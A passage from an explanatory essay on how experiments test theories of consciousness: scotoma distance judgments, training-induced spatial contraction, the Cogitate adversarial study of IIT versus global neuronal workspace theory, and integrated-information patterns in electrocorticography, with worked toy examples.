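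In the main task, two dots appear on opposite sides of the scotoma, and another two appear in the intact half of the visual field. The patient says which pair is further apart. A computer adjusts the spacing of the intact pair between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value until the patient is equally likely to choose either pair. If dots 20 degrees apart across the scotoma looked as far apart as dots 16 degrees apart in the intact field, the ratio would be 0.8, meaning that the experienced distance had shrunk by a fifth.

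IIT predicts a ratio below 1, and active inference predicts a ratio of 1, or no shift. Neurorepresentationalism allows either no shift or a modest one below 1. In simulations of an attentive observer who completes 300 trials, the method can detect a shift of about 6 percent.

Some earlier reports lend some support to IIT. Clinicians have described a "thin man" effect, in which objects that extend across a scotoma look compressed. But the only previous attempt to assess the effect directly involved two patients, used only vertical lines as stimuli, and relied mostly on qualitative methods. Haun and colleagues aim to recruit 24 patients per group and a similar number of people for comparison.

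They will classify each patient separately and then look at the distribution. Contraction in most patients would favour IIT, no shift in most would favour active inference, and a mixture would fit neurorepresentationalism best. The last rule seems to give neurorepresentationalism an advantage. Lesions differ in size and position between patients, so a mixture could also arise if IIT were right but only some lesions destroyed enough of the relevant cortex.

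A lesion also changes much more than the causal powers of silent neurons. Surviving neurons lose some of their input and may respond differently to the dots, which would alter their representational geometry too. Consistent contraction would be good evidence that early visual cortex helps determine how much space people experience, but weaker evidence that it does so through its cause-effect structure rather than its activity patterns.

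By early December 2026, no team had published results from the mouse, blind-spot or scotoma experiments. The blind-spot team had expected results by the end of 2025. In November 2026, the scotoma team said its collection of patient data was advanced but not yet finished.

### Changing distance by training

The best existing evidence that connections affect experienced space comes from an experiment with healthy people that Chen Song, Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi published in 2017 as *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*. Participants watched two points flash simultaneously at separate places in the visual field. Neurons that are repeatedly active together tend to strengthen their connections, so the flashes should have strengthened the lateral connections between the two groups of neurons that responded to them. According to IIT's account of space, stronger connections should make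 the two locations seem closer together.

After training, participants did perceive the distance between the two locations as shorter. The contraction extended to untrained locations further out on either side of the pair. It was much weaker when the trained locations were very close together or too far apart for lateral connections to reach from one to the other. A general change in how people answered the questions would not easily explain this pattern, because such a change should not depend on how far connections in the cortex reach.

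The experiment measured perceived distance but not the connections, so it tests a predicted effect of a change in causal structure. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* cites it as suggesting that a change in connectivity alone can reshape spatial experience. The experiment doesn't support the word "alone", because stronger connections would probably change the neurons' responses as well.

In an invented example, before training, a dot at the first location makes two groups of neurons fire 10 and 0 times, and a dot at the second makes them fire 0 and 10 times. The distance between the two patterns is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. After training, each group also excites the other a little, so the counts become 10 and 2 for the first dot, and 2 and 10 for the second. The distance falls to √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. Someone who derives perceived distance from representational geometry would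 therefore also expect it to contract. To separate the views, an experimenter would have to show that perceived distance contracted without any change in the distances between patterns, or that it contracted more than the change in those distances could explain.

### Pattern similarity in the first Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium's first experiment is much larger and does not alter the brain's wiring. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compares IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, the version of global workspace theory that gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

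The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images were easy to see, and on many trials they were irrelevant to the task. Of the participants, 120 had functional MRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

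| What IIT's proponents predicted | What the experiment found |
|---|---|
| The back of the cortex gives the best information about what people see, and prefrontal activity adds none | With the electrodes, a computer told faces from objects with over 95 percent accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70 percent from prefrontal cortex, and adding prefrontal activity did not help |
| Activity at the back of the cortex tracks the content for as long as people see it | It did for some kinds of content but not for others |
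| Areas selective for faces or objects stay synchronised with early visual cortex throughout | The synchrony was brief and at lower frequencies than predicted |

The consortium tested the second prediction with a form of RSA that compares moments as well as images. For each pair of moments in the 1.5-second trials, the researchers calculated whether the activity patterns for a face and an object differed more than those for two images of the same category. If this is still true when a pattern from 0.3 seconds is compared with one from 1.3 seconds, the brain has distinguished the two categories in a consistent way for a full second.

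In recordings from electrodes over the back of the cortex, the difference between faces and objects lasted as IIT's proponents had predicted, and so did information about which object a person was looking at. Information about which way a face was turned was weak and disappeared after half a second, although the face stayed on the screen and presumably kept looking the same to the participants. The similarity analysis of the MEG data supported neither theory. Lasting activity was also uncommon in single electrodes, with only 25 of the 657 at the back of the cortex tracking how long an image stayed visible.

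These results bear on geometry as much as on IIT. Ferrante and colleagues note that other theories that locate experience at the back of the cortex, such as Malach's, may share the second prediction. If the relations among activity patterns fix what an experience is like, those relations should last as long as the experience does. The lasting difference between faces and objects therefore fits both IIT and the geometric view. The early loss of information about face orientation is hard for either to explain, unless the electrodes missed the neurons that still distinguished the orientations.

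### Missing synchrony and the reply from IIT's proponents

The prediction about synchrony is more distinctive of IIT. When someone sees a face, neurons in one area respond to the fact that it is a face, while neurons in early visual cortex respond to its contours and position. According to IIT, these features are bound together in the experience, so the causes and effects of the two groups of neurons must overlap. IIT's proponents expected active neurons with overlapping causes and effects to synchronise, so they predicted synchrony between the two groups in the gamma range (60 to 90 cycles per second in the MEG analysis).

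Ferrante and colleagues found early synchrony between object-selective areas and early visual cortex at 2 to 25 cycles per second, but it ended within about 0.75 seconds. Most of it came from both areas responding to the appearance of the same image. Using a different measure, which tracks joint changes in signal strength, they did find a connection between these areas in the gamma range, but it was also brief. They call the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT in their results.

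Global neuronal workspace theory also failed an important test. It predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appears and another when it disappears, but in the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both.

IIT's proponents accept that the synchrony prediction failed. In a response published with the results, they argue that the findings as a whole support their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They give several possible reasons for the failure:

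- Only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas V1 and V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.
- The analysis included electrodes that were active for only part of a trial, whereas the plan had required activity throughout.
- Small eye movements, which became more frequent after half a second, might have moved the image onto different neurons in early visual cortex.
- The binding might produce synchrony at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

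The first reason is strong, and the consortium lists the sparse sampling as a limitation. The third could also explain the loss of information about face orientation, and denser electrode recordings could test it. The last is weaker because it changes the prediction after the result was known, and the low-frequency synchrony didn't last as long as the images either.

Synchrony is only loosely related to cause-effect structure. When both units of the copying loop are ON, the loop is a complex, but the units stay ON and so have no rhythms to synchronise. A flickering lamp can also synchronise two neurons that have no influence on each other. The failed prediction therefore counts against what IIT's proponents expected a cause-effect structure to look like in recordings, and only indirectly against the claim that the structure is the experience.

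Ferrante and colleagues say that they tested each theory's proposed implementation in the brain because its mathematical core is difficult to test directly. They add that a theorist could respond to bad results by changing the implementation and keeping the core. The gap between implementation and core also limits how much successful predictions support IIT. Many theories give the back of the cortex an important role, so accurate decoding from that region does little to support IIT's claim that experience is identical to cause-effect structure.

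### Perception and task in the Cogitate experiments

Everyone in the first experiment could see every image clearly. Participants in the second played a video game while images appeared in the background, and they sometimes failed to notice the images. According to the Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*, this design was meant to create more natural conditions in which a stimulus goes unseen.

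Comparing brain activity when people notice an image with activity when they miss it would be better evidence about whether an experience occurs than about what it is like. It would also test only a proxy for cause-effect structure.

Patterns of activity can also reflect the task that people are doing. In the first experiment, a computer that had learned to distinguish faces from objects during one task could also do so during another. That doesn't show that the distances between patterns follow the content more than the task, because decoding and similarity depend on different features of the patterns. Suppose two units respond as follows:

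| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Face, first task | 0 | 0 |
| Object, first task | 2 | 0 |
| Face, second task | 0 | 5 |
| Object, second task | 2 | 5 |

Unit A distinguishes faces from objects perfectly in both tasks. But a face and an object in the same task are 2 apart, while two faces in different tasks are 5 apart, so the distances depend more on the task than on the content.

If the face looks the same in both tasks, the distance of 5 can't be due entirely to how it looks. Anyone who infers experience from geometry therefore has the practical problem of separating the part of the geometry that matters for experience from the part that reflects the task. IIT's proponents face a similar problem, because they would have to identify the complex before they could say which differences in activity belong to the experience.

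### Patterns of integrated information

A smaller experiment came nearer to measuring what IIT describes. Andrew Haun and a different group of colleagues published it in 2017 as *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in six neurosurgical patients. Some images were easy to see. Others appeared to one eye while patterns flashed in the other, or appeared just before a masking pattern, so patients saw them only some of the time. The researchers could then separate what was on the screen from what the patient experienced.

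For small groups of electrodes, they estimated how much the group's past activity reveals about its present activity. They then subtracted the amount that remains if one treats the parts of the group as independent:

integrated information = information from the whole − information from the separate parts

We can apply this measure to the two-unit networks, starting each from a random state. In the copying loop, the pair's past state determines its present state, which gives 2 bits. A's past state carries no information about A's present state, and the same is true of B, so the separate parts give 0 bits and the difference is 2. In the self-copiers, the whole gives 2 bits and the separate parts together also give 2, so the difference is 0. The measure can therefore distinguish two networks that have identical dissimilarity matrices.

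Haun's team calculated this value for many overlapping groups of electrodes, producing a pattern for each condition. They compared these patterns with patterns based on entropy, which reflects how varied the activity is, and on mutual information, which here is the information from the whole without the subtraction. In areas sensitive to objects, the patterns of integrated information grouped according to what patients saw, but those based on the simpler measures did not.

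The finding suggests that how activity is integrated within an area contains information about experience that simpler measures miss. But the evidence comes from a proxy, because IIT's definition requires intervention and a search for the right units. The researchers observed the brain's activity without setting its state, and each electrode picked up the combined activity of a great many neurons. Observed activity can also look integrated when it isn't. A spot of light moving across the visual field activates one group of neurons and then its neighbour, so the first group's past activity predicts the second's present activity even if no connection joins them.

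The result doesn't favour cause-effect structure over representational geometry either. Entropy and mutual information describe the activity of a group of electrodes in one condition, while a dissimilarity matrix describes how much responses differ between conditions. But Haun's team had to compare its patterns across conditions to show that they matched what patients saw, so the evidence for these integrated structures came from how similar they were to one another.
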